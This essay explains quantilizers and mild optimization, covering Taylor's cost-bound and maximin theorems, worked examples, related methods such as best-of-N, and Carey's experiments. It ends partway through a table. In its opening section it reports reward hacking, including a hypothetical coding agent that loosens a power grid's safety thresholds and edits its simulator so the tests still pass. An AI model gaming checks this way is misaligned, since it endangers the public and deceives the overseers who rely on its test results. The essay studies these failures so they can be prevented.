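# Do worst-case cost bounds justify mild optimization?

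## Quantilizers, hidden costs and the question

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an artificial agent. The agent ranks the actions a trusted source might take by how well they score on its goal, keeps the best-scoring fraction and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the rule in 2015 as a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal while deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring action. Two theorems support it. One gives an upper bound on the harm a quantilizer can do through whatever its goal leaves out. The other shows that a quantilizer is the best strategy against an imagined opponent who decides where that harm falls. It is less clear whether the theorems give anyone a reason to build agents this way.

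### Why a high score can pick a bad action

*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an everyday example. Bob is planning a journey for Alice and considers only travel time. If she takes a helicopter and her driver speeds on the way to the helipad, the trip takes 57 minutes. Paying landowners to let the helicopter land closer, or having security staff clear the ground without permission, should bring it below 55. Bob then considers a private jet that uses the street outside as a runway, and a skydiving instructor who jumps with Alice onto the roof of the hotel. The plans get worse as they get faster, because Bob's measure leaves out money, law and Alice's nerves. This did no harm while he was comparing ordinary trains, which hardly differ in those respects. Once he searches hard enough, though, the fastest plans are those that sacrifice whatever the measure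 omits.

Software does the same, and researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that circled endlessly through one boost and never finished the race. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase its reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

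Some notation makes the problem exact. The score that the agent receives is its proxy utility, U. Write V for what an action is really worth to the designers. The hidden cost of an action *a* is the amount by which the proxy overstates that worth:

c(a) = U(a) − V(a)

The agent can calculate U but does not know c. The designers cannot write c down either, because if they could, they would subtract it from the score.

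An obvious remedy is to use a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action above some threshold rather than seeking the best one, but Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a threshold is not enough. Suppose the task is to produce at least one pink car, and any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success is acceptable. An extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, because a satisficer has no preference for ordinary actions over strange ones.

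### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer gets that preference from a base distribution γ, a probability distribution over actions that comes from a source the designers think is safe, such as human behavior. The designers don't have to know that every action in it is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, but a picker who selects as hard as possible for some feature may end up choosing from only bad apples.

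The agent also needs a number q between 0 and 1, which sets how selective it is. It ranks the actions by U and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under γ reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the agent keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It discards the rest and divides the probabilities it kept by q so that they sum to one. When q = 1, the agent acts exactly as γ would. As q approaches zero, the agent approaches a maximizer limited to actions that γ could have produced.

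This example applies the rule, with q = 0.2, to five plans for a journey like Alice's. The numbers are invented, and the 1% chance that a human planner would propose the parachute is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic short. U counts minutes saved, and c and V are in the same unit.

| Plan | γ | U | c | V | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet from the street, parachute to the roof | 0.01 | 100 | 300 | −200 | 0.05 | 5 |
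| Helicopter from a helipad | 0.09 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Car with a driver | 0.20 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Express train | 0.30 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary train | 0.40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The parachute and the helicopter account for 0.10 of the 0.20 probability that the agent may keep. The other 0.10 comes from the car, which keeps half of its probability under γ, and the trains are excluded. The last column gives the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent's policy than under γ. For a quantilizer, this ratio can never exceed 1/q, here 5, because only dividing by q raises a probability.

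A maximizer picks the parachute and gets a true value of −200. Imitation averages 31.9. The quantilizer averages 42, because it mostly picks the helicopter or the car and picks the parachute only one time in twenty. Its average hidden cost is also higher than imitation's, at 29 compared with 8.3. A stricter quantilizer, with q = 0.02, picks the parachute half the time, and its average true value falls to −70.

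Economists use a similar name, "quantile maximizer", for something else. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) axiomatizes this rule, which takes one quantile (the median, say) of each action's uncertain outcomes and chooses the action for which that quantile is highest. At the lowest quantile, it chooses the action with the best worst outcome, and at the highest, the one with the best possible outcome. A quantilizer's q is instead a fraction of the actions themselves, and the choice among them is random. A quantile maximizer still maximizes, so if the parachute has the best median travel time, a planner who maximizes the median of that score books the parachute.

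### Where the idea came from

Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. She published the definition and an optimality result in an online post in 2015. The fuller paper, *Quantilizers*, appeared in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the 2016 workshop proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

The claims made for quantilizers were fairly large. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, starts from an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer in its place would behave like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Selecting by score would favor useful and sometimes novel actions, and sampling from γ would keep them fairly predictable. On average, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of actions incurs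 at most 10 times the cost of γ, and one that samples from the top 1% incurs at most 100 times. MIRI also expected the rule to answer a standing objection to satisficers, that they might build a maximizer and hand it their task, because a quantilizer will seldom do so if such actions are rare under γ.

The same announcement listed weaknesses. Quantilizers depend heavily on how the designers specify γ, and they behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

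### Where such methods stand in practice

In Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues place quantilizers under "limited optimization", a family of designs that should prevent specification gaming even when nobody can detect the bad behavior during training. They do not expect quantilizers to be worthwhile, because quantilizing limits an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including the many places where the score is sound. They give no measurements to support this forecast. They add that most methods in the family remain untested in frontier AI systems. The exception is myopic training with approval feedback, in which an agent learns from short-run results and from an overseer's opinion of its plans.

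*MONA* (2025), which proposes that method, raises a different objection to quantilization, which is that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough". In this section's terms, someone has to choose q, and the example of the five plans shows how much that choice can matter.

Experiments with quantilizers proper are few and small. Carey built three test environments out of simple control tasks and a pinball game, gave each a misleading proxy score, and trained quantilizers on human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers ended with a higher true score than agents trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on one task, a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This result is consistent with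 the guarantee, which concerns the worst hidden cost that the assumptions allow, while the pinball game had one particular cost. A good worst-case bound therefore does not ensure a good result in a particular case.

Mild optimization still receives little research attention. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, still gives it its own entry but lists four outputs for the year, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a technique for interpreting neural networks. The counts are rough because each entry took only about two hours to compile, but the difference is large.

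Methods related to the quantilizer are much more common. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, or stop the training early, and that both limit how hard the model optimizes. Developers usually keep the model close with a KL penalty, which penalizes the average log density ratio, whereas a quantilizer caps the largest ratio. Marklund and colleagues' own theorem supports mild optimization in general. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They also prove that, however little information the designers supply, some proxy optimized to some limited degree does better than an uninformed policy. The theorem does not show how to find that degree.

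In best-of-N sampling, another relative of quantilization, a model produces N candidate answers and a learned reward model picks the one it scores highest. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so best-of-N obeys the same cap on the density ratio as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. It is still prone to reward hacking when N is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. Its method keeps the selection rule but lowers the scores of answers that look atypical.

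The most recent test of softer selection, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), studies robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A separate verifier scores 75 candidate actions. Instead of taking the top-scoring action, the softer rule draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. A single parameter moves the rule from a uniform draw, which reproduces the unsteered model, to ordinary best-of-N. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings added 8 or 9 points, and the softest setting lost most of that gain. No one setting was best on both safe completion and violations under every type of verifier error, and the paper describes the method as a modest mitigation. Unlike a quantilizer, the rule has no cut-off, but it shares the practical difficulty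 that *MONA* raised, which is that the right degree of mildness depends on errors the designer cannot see.

### Three claims

People who cite the theorems in favor of quantilizers may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different in kind.

The cost bound is the weakest claim. If hidden costs are never negative, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of γ. This follows arithmetically from the cap on the density ratio. In the example, the limit is 5 × 8.3 = 41.5, and the actual figure is 29. But if actions drawn from γ are already costly on average, five times that cost may be ruinous.

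A stronger claim is that the quantilizer is the best strategy against an adversary. Suppose the designers know only that c is never negative and that its average under γ is at most some cost budget, k. A hypothetical adversary, who represents the worst case, then picks the worst c that fits those conditions. A policy's guaranteed value is the lowest expected true value it can then have, and the maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. The maximin policy is a quantilizer, and Carey states the result in this form.

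The best quantilizer need not be the one the designers had in mind. If k is 8.3 in the example, the adversary does the most damage to the quantilizer with q = 0.2 by putting the whole budget on actions that the quantilizer has made five times likelier. This leaves a guaranteed value of 71 − 41.5 = 29.5. Imitation guarantees 31.9, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees 39.8. So the theorem identifies a family of policies, but the best member depends on U, γ and k, and somebody has to estimate k.

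The third claim is that all this gives a principled reason to optimize mildly. No theorem can establish that alone. The claim also requires that real hidden costs resemble the ones the adversary may choose from, that γ is as safe as k implies, and that costs do not change when the agent's policy changes. It further requires a reason to judge a policy by its worst case. A designer with a fair idea of where the hidden costs lie could weigh them by their probability, and might choose a policy that is not a quantilizer. A designer who still defends maximin may be relying on ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Decision theorists disputed whether that preference is reasonable long before anyone proposed quantilizers.

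## How the cost bound becomes a game against an adversary

Both of Taylor's theorems rely on the fact that a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. The first theorem uses this cap to bound expected cost. The second starts from the bound and derives the quantilizer. An adversary becomes useful only afterwards, when someone has to choose q.

### From the density ratio to the bound

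Write Q for the quantilizer's policy, π for any policy at all, and E_π[c] for the average hidden cost of actions drawn from π. The cap is then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action *a*

The quantilizer takes each action a above the cut-off with probability exactly γ(a)/q and never takes those below it, so the bound of γ(a)/q needs checking only for the action at the cut-off. Carey supplies this step. The actions at or above the cut-off have a total probability of at least q under γ, so after subtracting the quantilizer's probabilities for the higher actions, at most γ(a)/q is left for the one at the cut-off.

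Now suppose that no hidden cost is negative. Multiply both sides of the cap by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

This completes the proof of the first theorem. The multiplication step requires the assumption about signs, because a negative cost would reverse the inequality for that action.

The argument does not use the proxy utility U. An agent that samples from the lowest-scoring tenth of actions obeys the same bound as one that samples from the highest-scoring tenth. So the bound is a reason to limit how far a policy departs from γ, but not a reason to rank actions by their score.

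The limit can also be loose. In the journey example, the expected cost was 29 against a limit of 41.5, because only the parachute and the helicopter became five times likelier, and they account for just 4.8 of the average hidden cost of 8.3 under γ. The limit is exact only when the whole cost falls on actions that become likelier by the full factor of 1/q.

### The converse

In her 2015 post, Taylor asked which policies satisfy the bound for every non-negative cost function at once:

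E_π[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q for all c ≥ 0

Her proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy π breaks the cap at some action *b*, so that π(b) is greater than γ(b)/q. Let *b* have a cost of 1/γ(b) and every other action a cost of zero. The average cost is then 1 under γ and π(b)/γ(b) under π, which is more than 1/q, so the bound fails for this cost function. (If γ never takes *b*, any positive cost on *b* averages zero under γ and more than zero under π, so the bound fails again.) In the journey example, γ books the parachute one time in a hundred and a maximizer books it every time. A cost of 100 on the parachute alone averages 1 under γ and 100 under the maximizer.

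A requirement about infinitely many cost functions therefore reduces to one inequality per action. The policy with the highest expected score gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. This policy is the quantilizer. Any other policy that obeys the cap gives probability to some action while a better or equally good one is still below its cap. Moving probability to the action below its cap raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged. In this sense, as MIRI put it, quantilization is optimal among low-cost strategies.

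This version has no cost budget, and q is given. The requirement is strong because it must hold "for every cost function", including those that nobody believes in, such as one that puts all the harm on the ordinary train. A designer who was certain that trains are harmless could let the agent exceed the cap there at no risk, but the requirement makes no exception for such knowledge.

### Taylor's adversary

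Taylor returned to the result in 2016, in *Another view of quantilizers*, and treated it as an estimation problem. U is now an estimate of the true value V. The designers know that the average size of the estimate's error is at most k for actions drawn from γ. They want a policy that does well for every V that fits this condition.

Here U can understate an action's value as well as overstate it. But an adversary who wants the agent to do badly would never use any of the budget to make an action better than its score. Only overestimates matter in the worst case, so the error can again be treated as a hidden cost that is never negative. Carey motivates the same budget by imagining a teacher who may leave something out of the instructions but should then demonstrate it properly. If the teacher does, whatever the score omits does little harm in the demonstrations.

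The game is

maximize over π the minimum over c of E_π[U − c], where c ≥ 0 and E_γ[c] ≤ k

The adversary's half is the easier one to solve first. Suppose the adversary puts a cost of *x* on action *a*. This uses γ(a) × *x* of the budget and reduces the agent's expected value by π(a) × *x*. Each unit of budget thus does π(a)/γ(a) units of damage, which is the density ratio. The adversary can do no better than to spend everything on an action where that ratio is largest. If M(π) is the largest ratio, the policy's guaranteed value is

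G(π) = E_π[U] − k × M(π)

The formula replaces the adversary with a penalty of k units of score for each unit of π's largest density ratio. An agent that maximizes G(π) therefore doesn't have to reason about an opponent or about c.

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* applies the same fact to an agent that moves through a series of states. Each of the adversary's basic strategies places a cost on a single state, and every other cost function worth considering is a mixture of these. One constraint per state is then enough to represent the adversary, and the game becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time.

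A policy that takes an action γ never takes has no guaranteed value, because the adversary can make that action as costly as it likes without using any of the budget. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) face the same problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, where they replace the cost budget with a correlation. Their adversary may choose any true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured over the situations that a reference policy visits. They also solve the adversary's half of the game first and then train the agent against the solution. Nothing limits how bad the true reward can be in situations the reference policy never visits, so their guarantee covers only agents that stay in situations the reference policy might visit.

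It remains to choose π. Take any policy whose largest density ratio is M, and compare it with the quantilizer that has q = 1/M. By the converse, the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high. Its largest ratio is no higher, so the adversary can't take more from it. Some quantilizer is therefore always among the best policies, and the search comes down to a single number. As long as q is no smaller than the top action's own probability under γ, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

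E_Q[U] − k/q

Taylor adds the option of doing nothing, which is worth zero. The agent then acts only if the best quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value. Acting with a probability between 0 and 1 gains nothing, because the guaranteed value is proportional to that probability.

### Which quantilizer is best

Taylor's post shows that the solution is a quantilizer "for some q", but neither Taylor nor Carey gives a formula for the best q. The derivation below is original, though it uses a standard identity from finance.

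Analysts of financial risk often look at the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which they call the conditional value at risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes it as the lowest average that can result from reweighting the outcomes so that none becomes more than 1/α times likelier. A quantilizer's expected score is the mirror image, the highest average under the same kind of cap. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the identity for losses, where the bad tail is the upper one, so it applies to scores as it stands. The average of the top fraction q equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

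t + (1/q) × E_γ[max(U − t, 0)]

The term max(U − t, 0) is the amount by which a score exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. Since the quantilizer's expected score is the smallest of these values, it is no greater than the value at any particular t. Subtracting k/q from both sides gives

E_Q[U] − k/q ≤ t + (1/q) × (E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] − k)

Now choose t so that the last bracket is zero:

**E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] = k**

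For any positive k there is exactly one such t, because the average excess shrinks as t rises. With this t, the right-hand side equals t for every q, so no quantilizer can guarantee more than t.

A quantilizer does guarantee t if its q is the probability, under γ, of an action that scores above t. The actions it keeps exceed t by k/q on average, because their total excess under γ is k and the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q. The adversary can reduce the average score by up to k/q, which leaves at least t.

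The threshold therefore separates the actions the agent keeps from those it discards. It also equals the value the agent can guarantee, because adding an action to the pool raises the guaranteed value as long as the action's score is higher than that value. A student's average mark works the same way, rising whenever a new mark is higher than the average so far.

The adversary's best cost function is

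c(a) = max(U(a) − t, 0)

This cost function uses exactly the budget k and cuts every score above t down to t, so no policy can average more than t. If the agent chooses the quantilizer and the adversary chooses this cost function, neither can do better by switching alone, so the two choices are an equilibrium of the game.

When the budget k is greater than the difference between the average score and the lowest one, t falls below the lowest score. Every action then scores above t, so q is 1 and the equation reduces to t = E_γ[U] − k, which is what imitation guarantees. If all the actions score about the same, even a small budget has this effect, because there is little to gain by selecting among them.

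At the other extreme, k can be so small that the best policy always takes the top action γ might produce. With a finite number of actions, this happens when k is less than the top action's probability under γ times its lead over the second-best action. So a worst-case designer with enough confidence in the proxy would maximize, but only over actions that γ sometimes takes.

### An example with ten actions

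Suppose that γ picks among ten actions with equal probability, that their scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and that k = 0.4. If the threshold lies between 7 and 8, three actions score above it, and the equation is

0.1 × [(10 − t) + (9 − t) + (8 − t)] = 0.4

The solution is t = 23/3, or about 7.67, which does lie between 7 and 8. The best quantilizer has q = 0.3 and picks one of the top three actions at random.

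| Policy | Expected score | Largest density ratio | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 9 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 7.67 |
| Imitation | 5.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The adversary's best cost function assigns a cost of 2.33 to the top action, 1.33 to the second and 0.33 to the third. These costs add up to 4, or 0.4 on average across the ten actions. Each of the top three actions is then truly worth 7.67, and the other seven are worth their scores, which are 7 or less.

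If the costs were fixed at these values, always taking the top action would also earn 7.67. But it guarantees only 6, because the adversary would respond by putting the full 4 on that action. The quantilizer has an expected loss of 1.33 no matter how the adversary divides the 4 among the quantilizer's three actions.

People new to quantilizers often ask why the agent keeps the very top of the ranking, where a bad action with a misleading score is most likely to be. The LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* suggests sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead. This doesn't help in Taylor's game, because the adversary moves the cost to the actions that remain. In the example with ten actions, an agent that drops the top action and samples from the next three has the same largest ratio, 3.33, and faces the same worst expected cost.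 Its expected score is 8 instead of 9, so it guarantees only 6.67.

That answer depends on which costs the adversary may choose. A reply in the same discussion points out that cutting off the top can be optimal if the proxy becomes inaccurate faster than the usual assumption allows. A designer who especially fears the extreme end of the ranking has a belief about where the hidden costs lie that the budget k does not represent.

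### An inequality and a decision rule

The first theorem holds regardless of the designer's attitude to risk, provided that no hidden cost is negative. The designer can calculate the multiplier 1/q without knowing k. A designer who does know k can also conclude that the quantilizer's expected true value is at least E_Q[U] − k/q, but this inequality does not determine which policy to choose.

To get from there to "use this quantilizer", a designer has to rank policies by their guaranteed values. This is the maximin rule, and it is built into the game, which takes the minimum over c before the maximum over π. In the journey example with k = 8.3, the threshold equation gives t = 39.83 and q = 0.6, so the maximin planner drops only the ordinary train from the plans γ uses. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees much less, 29.5. Yet with the hidden costs in the table, it averages 42, while the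 maximin planner averages exactly its guarantee of 39.83. This is because the ordinary train has no hidden cost, so the entire budget falls on plans the maximin planner keeps.

Neither figure contradicts a theorem. The maximin planner accepts a slightly lower value under the actual costs for protection against other costs that γ's average can't rule out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how seriously the designer takes those other costs. Someone with reliable cost estimates would take the helicopter, which has a true value of 60.

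Designers who set q by hand, without thinking about an adversary, also commit themselves to an assumption about the budget k if they defend the choice by maximin. Solving the threshold equation for k shows which budgets make a given q the best one. In the ten-action example, q = 0.3 is best for any k between 0.3 and 0.6. For the journey, q = 0.2 is a maximin choice only if k is 2.2, about a quarter of the true average of 8.3. A planner who chose q = 0.2 because it seemed moderate would be treating the human plans as far safer than they are.

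The reply about cutting off the top also discusses why anyone should plan for the worst possible true utility. One justification is that an agent searching for high scores is in effect searching for errors in the score as well as for real value, and an adversary is a simple model of this. The reply treats this justification as unsatisfactory and describes an alternative. If the designers know how the errors are distributed, they can calculate the best percentile to aim for and have the agent always take the action at that percentile, instead of drawing one at random. But small mistakes about the distribution can sometimes change the answer a lot, especially when large errors are fairly common. The maximin rule doesn't require an estimate of that distribution.

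## Which hidden costs the guarantee covers

Both theorems assume that no hidden cost is negative, so the score never understates what an action is worth. Without this assumption, the bound can fail. In the journey example, suppose Alice can work on the ordinary train, which makes it worth 20 more than its score. Its hidden cost is then −20, and the average hidden cost under γ falls from 8.3 to 0.3. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 never takes the train, so its hidden cost is still 29, well above the limit of 1.5 that comes from multiplying 0.3 by five. The average for the human plans is close to zero only because the benefit of the train offsets the harm from the other plans.

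### Overstatement and understatement

Carey worked out which policies have the best guarantee when hidden costs can be negative. Carey's framework, the robust reward problem, consists of a set of actions, a score U, a set of possible hidden rewards (hidden costs with their signs reversed) and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as γ. The agent doesn't know which hidden reward in the set is the real one, only that the average hidden cost under γ is at most k. Negative costs offset positive ones in this average.

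The best policy then depends on what else the designer knows about each action.

| What the designer knows | Condition | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The score understates no action by more than b | c(a) ≥ −b | A quantilizer |
| The score overstates no action by more than m | c(a) ≤ m | Maximizing or imitation |
| Neither limit | None | Imitation |

**Limited understatement.** Taylor's theorems cover the case where b is zero. For a positive b, add b to every hidden cost. The new costs are never negative and average at most k + b under γ, so the usual bound applies to them. Subtracting b again gives

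E_Q[c] ≤ (k + (1 − q)b)/q

In the journey example, k is now 0.3 and b is 20, so the limit is 81.5. This limit is valid, unlike 1.5, but far above the actual cost of 29.

The same shift extends the threshold equation from the previous section, a step that Carey does not take. The best quantilizer keeps the actions that score above s, where

E_γ[max(U − s, 0)] = k + b

and it guarantees s + b. In the example with ten actions and k = 0.4, the best q was 0.3 and the guaranteed value was 7.67. If the score may also understate an action by one point, the best q rises to 0.5 and the guaranteed value falls to 6.2. Once b exceeds 4.1, the best policy is imitation. So although a quantilizer is always best in this case, it may be the one with q = 1, which doesn't optimize at all.

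**Limited overstatement.** The score may omit benefits of any size, but it overstates value by at most m. A maximizer then guarantees the top score minus m, and imitation guarantees the average score under γ minus k. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of the two.

The proof looks for the action that the policy neglects most, meaning the one with the lowest density ratio. Call that ratio λ. The policy is equivalent to imitating γ with probability λ and otherwise following a second policy that never takes the neglected action. The adversary gives the neglected action a large hidden benefit and every other action a hidden cost of m, choosing the benefit so that the average under γ comes to k. The imitating part of the policy then earns the average score minus k. The second part earns at most the top score minus m. The policy as a whole earns a weighted average of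 the two, which cannot exceed the larger one. (As printed, the theorem puts every policy at or below both figures. That can't be right when they differ, since a maximizer and an imitator each guarantee their own figure.)

A quantilizer does badly here because it discards some actions completely, and the adversary can place all the hidden benefit on an action it discards. In the example with ten actions, the quantilizer with q = 0.3 never has the best guarantee of the three policies. If m = 3, always taking the top action guarantees 7, the quantilizer guarantees 6 and imitation guarantees 5.1. If m = 6, the figures are 4, 3 and 5.1.

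**No limit on either side.** Two actions are enough to show why only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose γ picks each of them half the time, and their hidden costs are +M and −M. The average under γ is zero, so even a budget of k = 0 does not rule these costs out. A policy that takes the costly action with probability p has an average hidden cost of

pM − (1 − p)M = (2p − 1)M

This is zero if p is exactly one half. If p is 0.51, it is 0.02M, which the adversary can make as large as it likes by increasing M. If p is less than one half, the adversary swaps the two costs and does the same.

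Carey extends the argument to any number of actions. A policy that differs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary gives the first a hidden cost and the second a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel under γ but leave a net cost under the policy. The adversary can scale both up without limit, so a quantilizer with q = 0.99 has no more protection against this than one with q = 0.01.

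### Net error and absolute error

Taylor's 2016 version also lets the score err in both directions, yet its solution is a quantilizer. The difference is in what k limits:

- Carey's condition limits the net error, E_γ[c] ≤ k.
- Taylor's condition limits the average absolute error, E_γ[|c|] ≤ k.

In the example with two actions, the average absolute error is M, so Taylor's condition requires M to be at most k. Hidden benefits count toward this limit instead of offsetting hidden costs.

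A weaker condition is also enough. If the designer limits only the average overstatement, E_γ[max(c, 0)], to k, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is still at most k/q. Counting hidden benefits as zero can only raise the calculated cost, and the original proof then applies. In the journey example, the average overstatement is 8.3 whether or not Alice can work on the train, so the limit is again 41.5.

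Both of these conditions are harder to check than a limit on the net error. The net error can be estimated by observing how things turn out overall when people act, which gives the average true value under γ, and comparing that with the average score. Estimating the average overstatement requires knowing how individual actions turned out, because good results from some actions can otherwise hide bad results from others. A long record of human behavior without disaster is therefore better evidence for a limit on the net error, which gives quantilizers no guarantee, than for the assumption that does give one.

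Taylor raised a form of this problem in 2015. Perhaps the remote consequences of small events (butterfly effects) make most ordinary actions either very good or very bad, and a superintelligence could predict which. Sampling from γ would then have a high expected cost and an equally high expected benefit. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost and lose the benefit. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

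The same thing can happen without remote consequences. Suppose half of a company's support staff rush and complete 12 calls an hour, while the other half are careful and complete 10. The score is the number of calls completed per hour. In each hour, a rushed worker gives wrong advice that does harm equivalent to 50 calls, while a careful worker prevents later problems, a benefit equivalent to 50 calls. An agent that imitates a random member of staff averages 11 in both score and true value. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always rushes, so its score is 12 and its true value is −38.

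This result is consistent with the cost bound, since the quantilizer's hidden cost of 50 is exactly twice the average overstatement under γ, which is 25. But a designer who looked only at the net error, which is zero, would have had no warning of that cost. Taylor's condition avoids this mistake, but it makes every policy's guaranteed value negative, because the average absolute error is 50 and k must therefore be at least 50. An agent with the option of doing nothing would take it, even though imitation is actually worth 11.

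The harm from selection depends on whether the side effects are related to the score. If wrong advice were equally common among fast and slow staff, a quantilizer would keep harm and benefit in the same proportions, and they would still cancel on average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about best-of-N, where the outcome depends on the proxy only through the curve of answers' average true utility at each percentile of the proxy score. A quantilizer's expected true value is the average height of the same curve over the top fraction q. Errors can therefore do a lot of harm if they cancel between high and low percentiles, but none if they cancel within a percentile.

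A designer who can measure true value on a sample from γ could estimate this curve instead of relying on the worst case. For best-of-N, *Whether or Where?* shows that one pool of answers is enough to estimate the result for every N up to the pool's size. Sampling helps less at the far end of the ranking, where any sample contains few actions, and it doesn't help with consequences too remote to measure.

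### Limits that make mildness unnecessary

Other assumptions favor plain maximizing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider a score whose error is at most some number ε for every available policy. Write U(π) and V(π) for a policy's expected score and expected true value. Let π* be the policy with the highest true value and π_U the one with the highest score. Then

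V(π*) ≤ U(π*) + ε ≤ U(π_U) + ε ≤ V(π_U) + 2ε

The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π_U. Maximizing the score therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best available policy. If ε is small, mild optimization can prevent little loss. If the designer knows only the error limit, the maximin rule also selects π_U, because each policy's worst-case value is its score minus the same ε, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

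*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a bound that separates the effects of overstated and understated scores. It implies that the loss from maximizing is at most the largest hidden cost of any action minus the hidden cost of the truly best action. A single action with a greatly overstated score can therefore cause a large loss, because the maximizer may choose it. Understatement does much less damage as long as at least one good action has a roughly accurate score.

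It is hard to know that a limit holds everywhere. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. Buckman and colleagues explain why this is likely for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. There are far more possible policies than the data can cover, and most of them are bad, so a maximizer will probably overestimate several bad ones and select one. These errors come from a shortage of data rather than from a goal that omits something, but the argument seems just as strong for a score that designers have checked on only a small share of the possible actions.

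A designer might also know that every hidden cost lies between zero and m and that the average under γ is at most k. In the example with ten actions, the adversary's best plan places a cost of 2.33 on the top action. If m is at least 2.33, the adversary can still do this, and the quantilizer with q = 0.3 remains best. If m is 2, the adversary can't, and always taking the top action guarantees 8, more than the quantilizer's 7.67. In general, when the score never understates an action's true value, a budget k favors quantilizing over maximizing only if the top action's hidden cost could exceed its lead over the threshold t.

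Limits on both sides also give a quantilizer some protection against errors that cancel under γ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if all errors lie within a range of width W, a policy's average error differs from the base policy's by at most W times the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. For a quantilizer, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit of (1 − q)W. In the call-center example, W is 100 and q is 0.5, so selection can add at most 50 to the average hidden cost, and it adds exactly 50. With q = 0.1, the limit rises to 90% of W. The paper also points out that such a bound limits the additional error but does not guarantee any improvement on the base policy.

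The designer can also change the score until maximizing it is safe, as *From Curiosity to Caution* does by penalizing atypical answers. If the penalty is small for typical answers and large enough for atypical ones, the reduced score never exceeds the true value. No hidden cost is then positive, which corresponds to m = 0 in the case of limited overstatement, and the answer with the highest reduced score has a true value at least that high. But the penalty has to be large wherever the original score is badly wrong, so the designer needs some information about where the errors are, which the budget k does not provide. Other assumptions, such as the limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lead to other policies.

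### Experiments with and without the guarantee

Carey's 2019 experiments included one task where the quantilizer theorem applied and two where it didn't.

| Task | Proxy score | True performance | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish in few steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
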